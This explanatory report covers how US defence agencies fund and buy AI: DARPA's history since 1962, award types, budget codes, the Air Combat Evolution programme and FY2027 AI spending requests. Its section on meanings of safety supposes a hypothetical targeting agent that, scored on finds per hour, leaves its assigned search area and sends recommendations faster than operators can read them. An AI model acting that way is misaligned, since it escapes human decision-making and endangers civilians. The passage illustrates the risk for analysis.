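# Military research agencies, AI funding and the competition for AI leadership

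## The agencies, the money and what counts as safety work

Governments that compete for leadership in artificial intelligence fund much of their research through defence and intelligence agencies. In the United States, a young Pentagon agency began funding university work on AI in the early 1960s. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) remains the largest public funder of American research in general, with half of all federal research and development money in fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Companies now outspend every agency on AI and build the most capable models themselves. The agencies have therefore also become customers and testers, and can influence how companies develop the technology through contracts and security tests.

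The statements of purpose of two US agencies that fund AI research leave little doubt that their task is to win a contest between states. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, exists "to create and prevent technological surprise". The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, said on its *Organization* page in 2013 that it aimed for an "overwhelming intelligence advantage over future adversaries". Its current *About Us* page is milder and describes helping those agencies work better and more efficiently.

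The language of rivalry also extends to civilian research. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the White House's yearly account of federal computing research, lists "U.S. global dominance in AI" among the aims of the whole federal effort, which includes health and agriculture agencies. Military and civilian funders differ more clearly in who will use the results and who decides whether they are good enough to use.

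### Who pays, and for what

DARPA runs no laboratories. It hires programme managers for terms of a few years, and each one designs a programme, chooses the teams and can end their funding. A programme normally stops at proof of concept, after which a "transition partner", often one of the armed services, has to develop the technology further. IARPA works in much the same way and hands its results to the intelligence agencies. It has no operations of its own and does not deploy technology.

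The service laboratories are closer to the eventual user. The Army and Air Force research laboratories and the Office of Naval Research employ their own scientists and fund outside ones, and each answers to its own service. According to *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, each laboratory proposes projects in the yearly budget round and senior officials then review them. One reviewer is the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees DARPA. The audit found that the under secretary has little power to shift the services' budgets towards department-wide priorities. The Pentagon is therefore several funders, and a priority announced by its leaders may not affect a laboratory's budget.

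The Pentagon's AI office has a different job, getting working tools to military users. It was called the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) until November 2026, when it became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as "decisive military superiority across every domain" in a statement carried by Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Since August 2025 the office has reported to the same under secretary as DARPA (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). Its best-known responsibility is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and supports command decisions. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported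 that the office's website now names only two officials and that spokespersons would not confirm who directs Maven, which for now leaves outsiders unable to tell who is accountable for the system's failures.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the last in this group, is the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and code-making agency. It intercepts foreign communications, protects the government's most sensitive networks, and does much of its research in-house and in secret.

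On the civilian side, the National Science Foundation pays for basic research, mostly at universities, and like DARPA it has no laboratories. The Energy Department has seventeen laboratories, with some of the world's largest supercomputers and thousands of staff scientists. The department is only loosely civilian, because it also houses the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and reports its own AI research. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, recently renamed CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and develops ways to measure them. Its role has changed more than once since it was founded as the US AI Safety Institute.

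Public accounts cover the two groups unevenly. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, IARPA's parent, takes part in the council's coordinating programme but does not appear among the bodies that report AI research spending through that programme.

### From an idea to a purchase

Congress allocates defence research money by organisation, but the Pentagon also classifies it by type of work, using codes from 6.1 to 6.8. *Department of Defense Research, Development, Test, and Evaluation (RDT&E)* (Sargent, 2022) reproduces the official definitions. An invented project helps explain them. It is a targeting aid that searches drone video for mobile missile launchers and marks them on an operator's screen.

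The work starts as basic research (6.1), which is study without a specific product in mind. A university group wins money to find out how a neural network can recognise an object when most of it is hidden. The group may never have thought about launchers. A few years later an Army laboratory takes up the method as applied research (6.2), which looks for ways to meet "a recognized and specific need". The laboratory, still not working on a particular drone, trains a network on aerial pictures of vehicles under trees and measures how often it fails.

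In advanced technology development (6.3), a company connects the software to a camera and a ground station and tests the whole system in simulation or in a field experiment. Many projects end at this stage, since under the regulation a 6.3 project should aim to leave the laboratory but is not guaranteed a successor. The Pentagon calls these first three codes science and technology. They received 13% of its main research account in fiscal year 2025, compared with 37% for upgrades to systems already in service or cleared for full production.

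If a service wants the aid, it pays for a prototype in realistic conditions (6.4) and then for system development and demonstration (6.5). At 6.5 the engineers work to "validated requirements", an approved statement of what the system has to do, and testers try versions close to the final product. Procurement comes next, out of a separate appropriation that buys the finished article in quantity. When the enemy fields a new launcher, code 6.7 pays to retrain the network. (Code 6.6 covers test ranges and management.)

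Software often doesn't follow this order. Code 6.8, which the Pentagon added in its budget request for 2021, lets pilot programmes pay for development, testing, purchase and modification from the same funds. A commercial AI model may also arrive almost finished, without having gone through any of the earlier stages at public expense. This matters for safety because outside researchers are most likely to study a method and publish its faults during those early stages. When a model enters at the prototype stage, the buyer has only the evidence its maker chose to gather and whatever else the buyer thinks to ask for.

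### Grants, contracts, prizes and other transactions

The form of an award determines how much an agency can require of the recipient. The University of Pittsburgh compares the usual forms for its researchers. With a grant, the money typically comes as an annual lump sum, the recipient reports once a year, and the lead scientist is fairly free to change course and has less responsibility for producing results. A contract ties payment to deliverables and milestones, requires frequent reports and makes the recipient responsible for the results. A cooperative agreement falls between the two, and the agency takes a substantial part in the work. The university group in the example would most likely hold a grant, unlike the company building the prototype.

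With a prize, the agency announces a goal and pays only after someone reaches it, so the entrants usually bear the cost of failure. DARPA offers up to $10 million this way, mainly to attract inventors who would never answer an ordinary call for proposals.

The Defense Acquisition University's *Other Transactions* describes an "other transaction" as a binding agreement other than a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The federal purchasing rulebook does not apply, so the two sides can negotiate ownership of inventions, accounting and nearly everything else. Laws on procurement integrity and the use of public funds still bind them. Congress gave DARPA the power to use these agreements in 1989 and later extended it to the whole Defense Department. MITRE's *Agencies Authorized to Use OT's* lists the National Science Foundation and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence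 as also having versions of this power.

Two kinds of agreement matter for AI. A research agreement covers basic, applied or advanced research and, according to DAU's *Research Other Transactions*, carries no right to a later production order. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, it should also avoid duplicating work in existing Pentagon programmes as far as practicable. A prototype agreement is more powerful because, if the Pentagon awarded it competitively and the prototype succeeds, the same company can receive the production order without another competition. The legal definition of a prototype includes a new military use of a commercial product, which describes much of what AI companies sell.

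GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) shows that companies that avoid defence work because of its accounting rules and slow awards will sometimes sign these agreements. But the Pentagon committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in fiscal year 2024 without knowing how many of them led to production. Of 18 weapon programmes that the auditors examined, ten planned to return to standard contracts for production, which officials said give a better view of a contractor's costs. In one of the larger cases, which resembles the invented aid, Microsoft adapted a commercial headset to help soldiers see their surroundings and find targets, under a production agreement originally worth up to $21.9 billion. Hardware and software faults delayed it, and the Army later cut the programme back.

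IARPA has recently taken a further step to speed up acquisition. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a standing call with a special focus on cyber and AI security. Under the call, a company submits a proposal once, and several agencies may select it from a vetted pool.

Standard contracts include ready-made clauses on inspection and the government's rights to data. The drawback of an other transaction for safety work is that the government has the right to see a model's test results, or to examine the model again after an update, only if someone negotiated it.

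### Three things "safety" can mean

A funder, a general and an AI researcher can all say they want safe AI but mean different things. For the operator, a safe system is one that works reliably. The military's usual term is "assurance", which means evidence that a system will perform as required under stated conditions. The Pentagon's AI office has paid for assurance tools, and budget text copied in HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* lists "AI assurance, safety, and performance testing" among its aims.

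Safety can also mean security against enemies. An opponent might paint a launcher so that the network classifies it as a bus, slip false pictures into the training data, or steal the model. A system that keeps working despite such attacks has adversarial robustness. This must be tested separately, because a network can do very well on ordinary pictures and still fail badly on pictures designed to fool it.

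In the widest sense, a safe system does not endanger the public or escape human control. The people at risk may have no connection with the operator, and the danger may come from the system doing something nobody asked it to do.

The targeting aid can pass on reliability and still fail badly on public safety. Suppose it is required to find at least 95% of launchers and wrongly mark no more than one in 200 other vehicles. On a test range with 100 launchers and 200 trucks, it marks 95 launchers and one truck. Nearly every mark is right, so the operators learn to trust it. The service then flies it over a city with ten launchers and 20,000 other vehicles. Its error rates are the same, so it still meets the requirement, but it marks nine or ten launchers and about 100 cars, vans and buses. More than nine in ten marks are now on civilian vehicles. An operator who learned to trust the aid on the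 range, and has only a few seconds for each mark, may approve most of them.

A defence official could fairly reply that this is a bad requirement. The law of war obliges armed forces to take precautions for civilians, and a better requirement would limit the share of false marks in crowded places. The reliability test would then cover some of the public's safety, which would be a real benefit, but it would not cover all of it. A requirement covers only the harms its writers foresaw, and those writers are on the operator's side. No wording would protect people from an operator who deliberately points an accurate system at them.

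Loss of control is harder still to specify in advance. An upgrade could turn the aid into an agent, software that chooses its own steps towards a goal. This is plausible, since the Pentagon's AI office, when it was still the CDAO, planned to deploy "initial targeting agents" within the first year of a project with the US command for the Indo-Pacific. If this hypothetical agent were scored on launchers found per hour, it might start to search outside the area its operators assigned and send recommendations faster than anyone could read them. Each find would be correct, so the operators would see the score rise even though humans were no longer deciding anything.

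Federal budget categories do not separate these meanings of safety. The National Science and Technology Council sorts AI research into six areas, none of them named for harm to the public or loss of control. Work on controllability and interpretability (methods for finding out why a system behaves as it does) appears under "security and resilience", alongside defence against cyberattack. Such work can serve all three kinds of safety, so the heading alone does not show whether the government is neglecting any of them. An army has strong reason to fund reliability and security, because it can lose battles if its systems break down or the enemy deceives them. It also has some reason to fear losing control of a system, since its own troops are nearest. It has much less incentive to prevent harm to strangers, unless a law, a contract or public outcry holds it responsible.

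## How DARPA has funded artificial intelligence since 1962

DARPA funds most of its AI research through programmes with a stated goal, several rival teams and an end date. In the 1960s the agency mostly gave money to a few university laboratories it trusted. It gradually moved towards goals and tests after Congress began to ask what the military was getting in return.

### How a programme runs

A DARPA programme manager begins with a goal that nobody can yet reach and a way to measure progress towards it. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, would not approve a programme until its manager had answered six questions, which *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) lists. They included what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what the "mid-term exams" would be. DARPA now has "seedling" funding for ideas still too doubtful for a full programme, meant to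 move them from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

The agency then publishes a call for proposals, and the manager funds several teams, preferably with different approaches to the same problem. The teams face tests on fixed dates, and one that does badly may lose its funding to another team. After that, a transition partner takes over the result or, more often, the work stops. Roland and Shiman put the failure rate at perhaps 85%, which DARPA accepts because it backs projects that are unlikely to succeed.

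In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, then head of DARPA's computing office, started a speech programme. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts wanted a computer that could understand 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. He committed $3 million a year for five years and funded five main groups.

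At the end of the five years, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated two systems and the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN) demonstrated one. Two other groups had built a fourth together, but nobody tested it. Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have beaten it, but nobody had settled the details of the final test at the start. The researchers and DARPA's managers therefore disagreed about whether the programme had succeeded, and DARPA dropped the five-year follow-up programme that Roberts had planned.

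DARPA returned to speech research on a large scale in 1984, and this time it agreed the tests with the teams beforehand. Yearly evaluations on shared material attracted even groups that DARPA did not fund, and the best techniques spread quickly. But the National Research Council notes that the range of approaches may have narrowed as everyone adopted what had scored well. Safety faces a similar risk, because teams that compete on a measured score have little reason to work on a property that the manager left out of the test. DARPA has had to start separate programmes on explanation and robustness.

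### Licklider's office and its favoured laboratories

AI was a small field when DARPA, then called ARPA, opened its Information Processing Techniques Office in 1962. The Rockefeller Foundation had paid $7,500 towards the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched the field, and the Air Force and Navy were supporting modest projects. The office's first head was J. C. R. Licklider, an experimental psychologist who hoped people and computers would think together as partners.

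Licklider funded people and institutions more than projects. Under him and his successors, the office built up eight university "centers of excellence", gave at least three of them generous contracts at three-year intervals, and sometimes approved proposals within days. Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received about $2.3 million a year, with few specific objectives, and spent roughly a third of it on AI. Allen Newell, whose group at Carnegie Mellon was also favoured, fondly recalled the terms: "that was our money now to go do what we wanted with".

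By later standards, the arrangement was far too cosy. Licklider apparently reviewed the Project MAC proposal without outside advice, and he later returned to MIT to direct the project. Roland and Shiman were surprised to find so few complaints about this, even from researchers outside the circle. One reason was the success of the computing research the office funded. It supported early computer graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. It also paid for the internet's forerunner, which carried its first signal between two Californian laboratories on 29 October 1969, according to DARPA's *ARPANET* (2020). The office kept funding AI too, although it took longer to produce anything useful.

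Concentrating money in a few laboratories had a less visible drawback, since those laboratories could decide which ideas the whole field took seriously. Roland and Shiman point to the writer Daniel Crevier's claim that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT nearly halted American work on neural networks, the basis of today's AI, with a critical book in 1969. The example is only suggestive because the book was not a funding decision, but researchers with unfashionable ideas had few other places to ask for money.

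### The Mansfield Amendment and the cuts of the 1970s

During the Vietnam War, many in Congress came to think the Pentagon was out of control. Senator Mike Mansfield attached a provision to the defence legislation for 1970 to keep the Pentagon to its primary business. Roland and Shiman describe the provision as a ban on basic research. The National Research Council describes it more narrowly, saying the Pentagon could still support basic research of "direct and apparent" use to specific military functions. Congress repealed the provision a year later, but the Pentagon kept its new rules. In 1972 Congress added "Defense" to ARPA's name as a further reminder.

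At first the amendment changed how the office described its research more than the research itself. Roberts recalled that in the office's submissions to Congress on AI "the possible impact was emphasized, not the theoretical considerations". He also had to add development work to the research so that he could defend the combination.

The harder change came when Heilmeier took over DARPA in 1975. In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill had written a sceptical survey of AI for his country's research council, and an American panel had then raised some of the same doubts. A group of AI researchers told Heilmeier that his job was to get money to good people and ask no questions, which he thought irresponsible. He demanded milestones and products, cut speech research drastically and put money into practical projects such as a simulated Navy command centre. Basic research fell from about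 60% of the computing office's budget at the start of the 1970s to 42% by fiscal year 1980.

The effect of the cuts varied among laboratories. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, although their laboratories had to write more reports and show more results. It is hard to say how much of the reduction Mansfield caused, because DARPA's total budget, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976, and Heilmeier had strong views of his own about what to fund.

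### Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993

Robert Kahn, who became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979, wanted to restore basic research. He believed that chips, AI and parallel computers (machines that divide a problem among many processors) were about to advance, and he preferred to fund them broadly and see what uses emerged. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, doubted that Congress would pay for anything so vague, and insisted on three military applications with target dates. Their argument led to DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan whose subtitle ends "Application to Critical Problems in Defense".

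In October 1981, the Japanese trade ministry announced a ten-year project to build a "Fifth Generation" of computers capable of human intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, warned Congress that the United States was about to lose another of its own inventions. Kahn and Cooper visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but they still used the threat of Japanese competition to argue for funding. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted. A senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee was so alarmed that he recommended spending substantially more than the $50 million Cooper had requested for the first year.

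Schwartz reported at the time that the budget nearly doubled to $95 million in fiscal year 1985. By DARPA's own accounts, the total was just over $1 billion over eleven years. About 60% was for industry, a sharp break with Licklider's practice. Most of the main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms.

**The Pilot's Associate**, for the Air Force, was meant to be a "virtual crew member" advising a fighter pilot. It combined five expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. They covered planning, tactics, the aircraft's condition, the surrounding situation and communication with the pilot. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a March 1988 simulation in which Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised on evasive action.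 The software took three hours to work through half an hour of flight, but this caused little concern because faster computers were on the way. The harder problems were that the five systems sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and that the software could not reliably recognise some manoeuvres and predict where they would lead. Lockheed partly fixed the conflicting advice, but the project ended without reaching a standard cockpit.

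**Battle Management**, for the Navy, did much better. DARPA's contractors installed a test system near the operations centre at Pacific Fleet headquarters in Pearl Harbor. It received the same live data as the centre but could not affect operations. Naval officers tried each version and reported its faults to the developers. By 1987 the system could do in 90 minutes some planning tasks that had taken fifteen hours, and the first of its expert systems was helping to monitor ships in the Pacific. A related system went to sea. Many of the Carnegie Mellon researchers who worked on this shipboard version had no security clearance, so they developed it on invented data, gave it to the Navy twice a year and relied on the Navy to tell them how it had performed.

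The Autonomous Land Vehicle was meant to scout for the Army, travelling more than thirty miles per trip at a top speed of almost forty miles an hour. The Army saw no pressing need for it and initially offered no money. Clinton Kelly, the DARPA manager who had helped to define all three applications, asked experienced vision researchers what the vehicle could achieve and when. He found their answers too cautious and "sort of added twenty percent to them", though he compromised when they objected. Their caution was justified, because no program could consistently turn camera data into a coherent picture of the ground ahead. DARPA cancelled the vehicle, but Carnegie Mellon kept its own research vehicles running.

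Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing a mixed verdict. Speech recognition met its ambitious targets, and a logistics program called DART was reportedly useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to justify everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. But the program never produced the machine intelligence it had promised. In the late 1980s DARPA quietly turned to high-performance computing, and Congress did not ask for an accounting. The historians side with Kahn in the quarrel between the two founders. Military deadlines helped where the technology was nearly ready, as in naval planning, but did not help produce the discovery that computer vision still needed.

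Their account deserves some trust because it is neither official nor wholly external. DARPA commissioned it, argued with the authors over who would control the findings and then withdrew its support. The director who first cancelled the contract thought a favourable history would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies would use a critical one against it.

### Objections to automated military decisions

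Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of an electronic discussion group at a Xerox laboratory in California. The group's members worried about computers and nuclear war. CPSR incorporated in March 1983, the year of the Strategic Computing plan, and soon became the leading critic of the Strategic Computing programme.

Its members argued that the three applications drove all the other work, so even a researcher working on chips or theories of the mind would end up contributing to "killer robots". They also asked who would make the decisions. The land vehicle was officially for reconnaissance, but it might soon become a robot tank, and then somebody would have to program its rules for opening fire. They doubted that any foreseeable computer could tell friendly troops, women and children from the enemy.

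Another objection concerned reliability. Two weeks after CPSR incorporated, President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles, partly from space. Critics said that nobody knew how to write software that large without errors, and that an error might start a nuclear war. Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons* collects his writings on the subject, including a 1985 article in *The Atlantic* that explained the software problem to general readers.

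DARPA came closest to replying to its critics when Cooper appeared before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee to argue for missile defence. Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed him on how much time the United States would have before it fired at Soviet missiles, and whether the president could realistically make the decision. Cooper called the question hypothetical and accused Biden of turning the hearing into a "carnival". Biden answered that he did not want the programme in the hands of someone like him. Pentagon officials were more tactful in their report to Congress on Strategic Computing, where they described people and computers as future "collaborators in the control of complex weapon systems". That description leaves open the critics' question of who decides when there is no time to confer.

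Critics were wrong to suspect that Strategic Computing was a cover for Star Wars. Roland and Shiman found no evidence of this, and Cooper privately opposed Star Wars and helped to move it out of DARPA. The critics' doubts about reliability, however, had support inside the programme. Major Carl Lizza and Captain Sheila Banks, who managed the Pilot's Associate for the Air Force, wrote in 1991 that techniques for verifying and validating systems of its kind were lacking. CPSR's protests seem to have had little effect on DARPA's plans, and Roland and Shiman think that they even raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon. The autonomous weapons that CPSR's members feared did not appear in those years because the technology did not work.

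### Prizes for driverless vehicles

DARPA returned to self-driving land vehicles in 2004, when it offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could drive itself fastest along a desert course of about 142 miles in California and Nevada, within a time limit. No vehicle finished, so DARPA did not award the prize. The best, from Carnegie Mellon, travelled a little over seven miles before it got stuck.

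The agency doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005, on a 132-mile desert course. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the ten-hour limit. Stanford University's car, Stanley, won in just under seven hours, ahead of two from Carnegie Mellon. The results improved so much in eighteen months partly because dozens of teams had learned from the first race where their machines failed. Sensors, computers and machine learning methods had also advanced greatly since the 1980s.

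In 2007 DARPA made the task harder by requiring the vehicles to drive about 60 miles through a mock town on a disused air base, obeying traffic rules among other moving cars. Eleven teams reached the final and six finished. Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize, and Stanford came second.

A prize on this scale would not have covered the cost of the teams' work. Universities, sponsors and volunteers carried much of it, although DARPA gave some of the 2007 entrants development money. The Army was the original customer for a driverless vehicle, but others put the results to wide use first. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the car project it began in 2009, which became the robotaxi company Waymo.

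### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA launched the Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to find out whether fighter pilots could come to trust an AI system in combat. It chose the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft, as the test problem because the rules are fairly clear and pilots know what good flying looks like.

The agency began with simulation. Eight teams trained software pilots, mostly by reinforcement learning. In this method, a program plays a huge number of practice fights and adjusts itself according to the score. The teams competed in a final tournament in August 2020. Heron Systems, a small company, beat much larger rivals, including Lockheed Martin, and its software then won all five fights against an experienced F-16 pilot.

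The contest made the software look more capable than it was. The software was given its opponent's exact position, which no real sensor can guarantee, and guns were the only weapon. It also won with head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

The developers had to deal with such rules when their software flew a real aircraft. AI software began flying the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew the plane in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the software off, but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won.

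The work then moved from one special aircraft to ordinary ones. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent is now flying an F-16, one of a group of standard jets that engineers have converted at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit controls the aircraft and its sensors without changing the jet's core software. A pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the AI and can return to manual control by flipping a switch. This arrangement is known as "human on the loop" because the pilot can step in but does not approve each move.

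Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that mock dogfights within visual range have become routine for such systems and that fights beyond visual range come next. DARPA has passed the converted jets to a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, which will test several AI agents in live flight. The aim is for human pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft. Nobody will be aboard those aircraft to use the cockpit switch, so supervised flights provide only part of the evidence the Air Force will need. Brigadier General James Valpiani, the programme manager at the time, said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

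Valpiani was due to leave DARPA that same month, and a successor had already arrived. The deputy, who comes from the Air Force's research laboratory, is staying to provide continuity. Having the customer's staff in the programme from early on reduces the risk that the work will end when DARPA loses interest.

### Dependence on one funder

In the 1980s, AI research depended heavily on DARPA, more for applications than for theory. In 1988, DARPA provided about 42% of federal money for basic AI research and 80% for applied research, according to figures the National Research Council reproduces. A theorist who lost DARPA's support could apply to the National Science Foundation or another agency, but a group that built working systems had almost no other source of federal money.

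Companies could be as vulnerable as universities. Several firms made expensive computers designed for LISP, the main programming language of AI, and Strategic Computing helped create their market. General-purpose workstations soon did the same work more cheaply, and the LISP machine business collapsed. Thinking Machines, which built a celebrated parallel computer with DARPA's help, also failed as a hardware maker. In Roland and Shiman's account, some observers disagreed with the company's admirers about why it failed, and blamed DARPA's support for shielding it from the market for too long.

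Funding could also be cut for reasons unrelated to the research. When a deficit-reduction law forced savings in the mid-1980s, President Reagan protected the Strategic Defense Initiative, and programmes such as Strategic Computing took a disproportionate share of the cuts. Saul Amarel, who then ran the computing office, spent much of his two years there trying to recover the money, and his plans for connecting the parts of Strategic Computing were largely neglected.

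When DARPA withdrew from a field, the fate of the work depended in large part on whether anyone else wanted it. After DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in the 1970s, IBM continued the work and hired James and Janet Baker, two Carnegie Mellon graduates from the cancelled programme who treated speech recognition as a statistical problem. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which won DARPA contracts from 1986 and in 1997 sold one of the first general dictation programs for continuous speech. The Stanford Research Institute had no comparable customer for Shakey, the mobile robot on which it had staked its AI laboratory. DARPA's turn away from robotics hurt the institute badly, although its advances in planning and machine vision lasted.

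## How rivalry between the United States and China becomes military AI spending

In the 1980s, DARPA's director won money from Congress by pointing to a Japanese computing project, even though he thought the project was on the wrong path. American officials now point to China, a more serious rival with a large military and strong AI companies. But they still have to decide what to buy in response to a general fear, and that decision depends on much besides China.

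### From a threat to a request

The process starts with an intelligence judgement. In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, the US intelligence agencies wrote that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. China's government had set the same date in a plan it published in 2017, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation.

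The Pentagon's leaders turn such judgements into priorities. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) of its budget summarises the current National Defense Strategy, which lists deterring China right after defending the homeland. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a separate AI strategy, before anyone had estimated its cost. It set up seven "pace-setting projects", including one to test new ways of fighting with AI and another on AI agents that help plan and manage battles. It also required the department to give its staff new commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy treats military AI as a race that the faster side will win, and it ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems that do not quite pursue what people intended.

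In April 2026, the Pentagon requested $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027 (October 2026 to September 2027), 44% more than the year before. The request included $58.5 billion for AI and related command networks. Most of that, $46.0 billion, was for a new "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers.

The Pentagon has been paying for scattered clusters of graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, it wants to use the money to replace them with a network of hardened data centres. These would be cleared for highly classified work and built at several sites at once, with commercial suppliers providing extra capacity at busy times. The intelligence agencies would share the system, and one official spoke of supporting AI throughout the federal government.

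Officials wrote in the budget overview that the project would help "win the AI arms race". They did not say in that passage how much computing power China's military has, or how much the United States would need to stay ahead of it. Competition with China therefore explains why the Pentagon wants more computers, but doesn't account for the $46 billion it wants to spend on them.

The size of the AI Arsenal request is uncertain. DefenseScoop found a figure of $29.5 billion in the detailed budget documents, compared with $46.0 billion in the overview. The Congressional Research Service gives the same $29.5 billion as the request for all command, communications and intelligence systems, a much wider category. Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* reports a procurement line of $4.2 billion for a programme that had received nothing in the two previous years. The larger sums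 may cover more years or more kinds of spending, since the overview calls its figure "multi-year". Nobody has publicly reconciled the figures.

### What Congress has done with the request

The Pentagon asked for the AI Arsenal funding as "mandatory" money, part of a $350 billion package outside the normal defence budget. Congress would have to pass the package through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a united majority party approve spending without votes from the other party. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, explained that the department wanted one-time increases and more freedom over when to commit the funds.

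Reconciliation also gives Congress less control over the details of spending. In an ordinary defence appropriation, an explanatory statement ties the money to budget lines. The Congressional Research Service notes that when Congress passed defence money through reconciliation in 2025, it set out broad purposes and specific weapons but left out that statement. Legislators therefore had fewer places to require the Pentagon to test AI systems in a certain way or report what it had bought.

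The package was struggling in Congress by the summer. MeriTalk's *House unveils $1.15 trillion defense bill for fiscal 2027* reported in May that the House's defence policy bill matched the regular request but left out the $350 billion. In July House Republicans proposed a smaller package with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted the budget resolution behind it by two votes. Mesa's *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (2026) reported that the Senate had not voted on one by the November elections. On 12 November President Trump urged Senate Republicans to act before Democrats took control of Congress in January. A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*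 (2026).

Senate appropriators moved part of the package into their draft of the regular budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts the sum at nearly $69 billion and highlights missile defence, F-35 fighters and $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. In the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the senators objected less to the package's purposes than to its use of one-time money. They argued that companies build factories when they expect orders every year, which one-time money does not assure. The Pentagon had also committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it.

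The autonomous warfare group had been due to receive $53.6 billion to spend over five years, so a cut to $3 billion is less drastic than it looks. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon's $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* that the Pentagon could ask for $10 billion for the first year and hardly change its plan. Byron Callan, a defence analyst, doubted that Congress would protect such programmes because, unlike the production lines for established weapons, they "don't employ a lot of people who vote".

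By 19 November 2026, neither the reconciliation package nor a regular defence appropriation for 2027 had become law. Congress had provided none of the money requested for the AI Arsenal, so the Pentagon could not use it to begin the last stage, signing contracts for the buildings and chips.

### American spending in figures

The Pentagon's headline AI figures are budget requests, and they cover far more than research. The best public source on research spending is the National Science and Technology Council's yearly report, which separates work mainly about AI from AI work within other fields, such as medical data or robotics. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* provides the figure for private investment.

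| Spending | Amount | Date and status | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon AI and joint command | $58.5 billion | Fiscal year 2027 request; not enacted | Data centres, AI software, command systems such as Maven, and $2.2 billion of AI research and development; $46.0 billion is for several years |
| Pentagon autonomy | $54.0 billion | Fiscal year 2027 request; not enacted | Autonomous and remotely operated craft, including some that need no AI, and factories to build them; $39.2 billion is for several years |
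| DARPA AI research | $324 million | Fiscal year 2025 estimate, from enacted funds | Work reported mainly as AI; excludes chips and cybersecurity |
| DARPA AI research | $242 million | Fiscal year 2026 request | Same |
| Civilian AI research | $1.5 billion, plus $1.7 billion inside other fields | Fiscal year 2025 estimate, from enacted funds | All reporting agencies except the Pentagon and the nuclear weapons agency |
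| Civilian AI research | $1.2 billion, plus $0.9 billion inside other fields | Fiscal year 2026 request | Same |
| Private investment in US AI companies | $109 billion | Calendar year 2024, actual | Funding raised by AI companies; excludes what large technology firms spend on their own research and data centres |

Despite talk of an AI race, the White House proposed cutting military AI research in 2026 by almost the same proportion as civilian AI research. For work mainly about AI, it requested about 23% less than the 2025 estimate for the Pentagon and DARPA combined, and about 23% less for the civilian agencies. The council cautions that actual spending on computing research tends to exceed the request.

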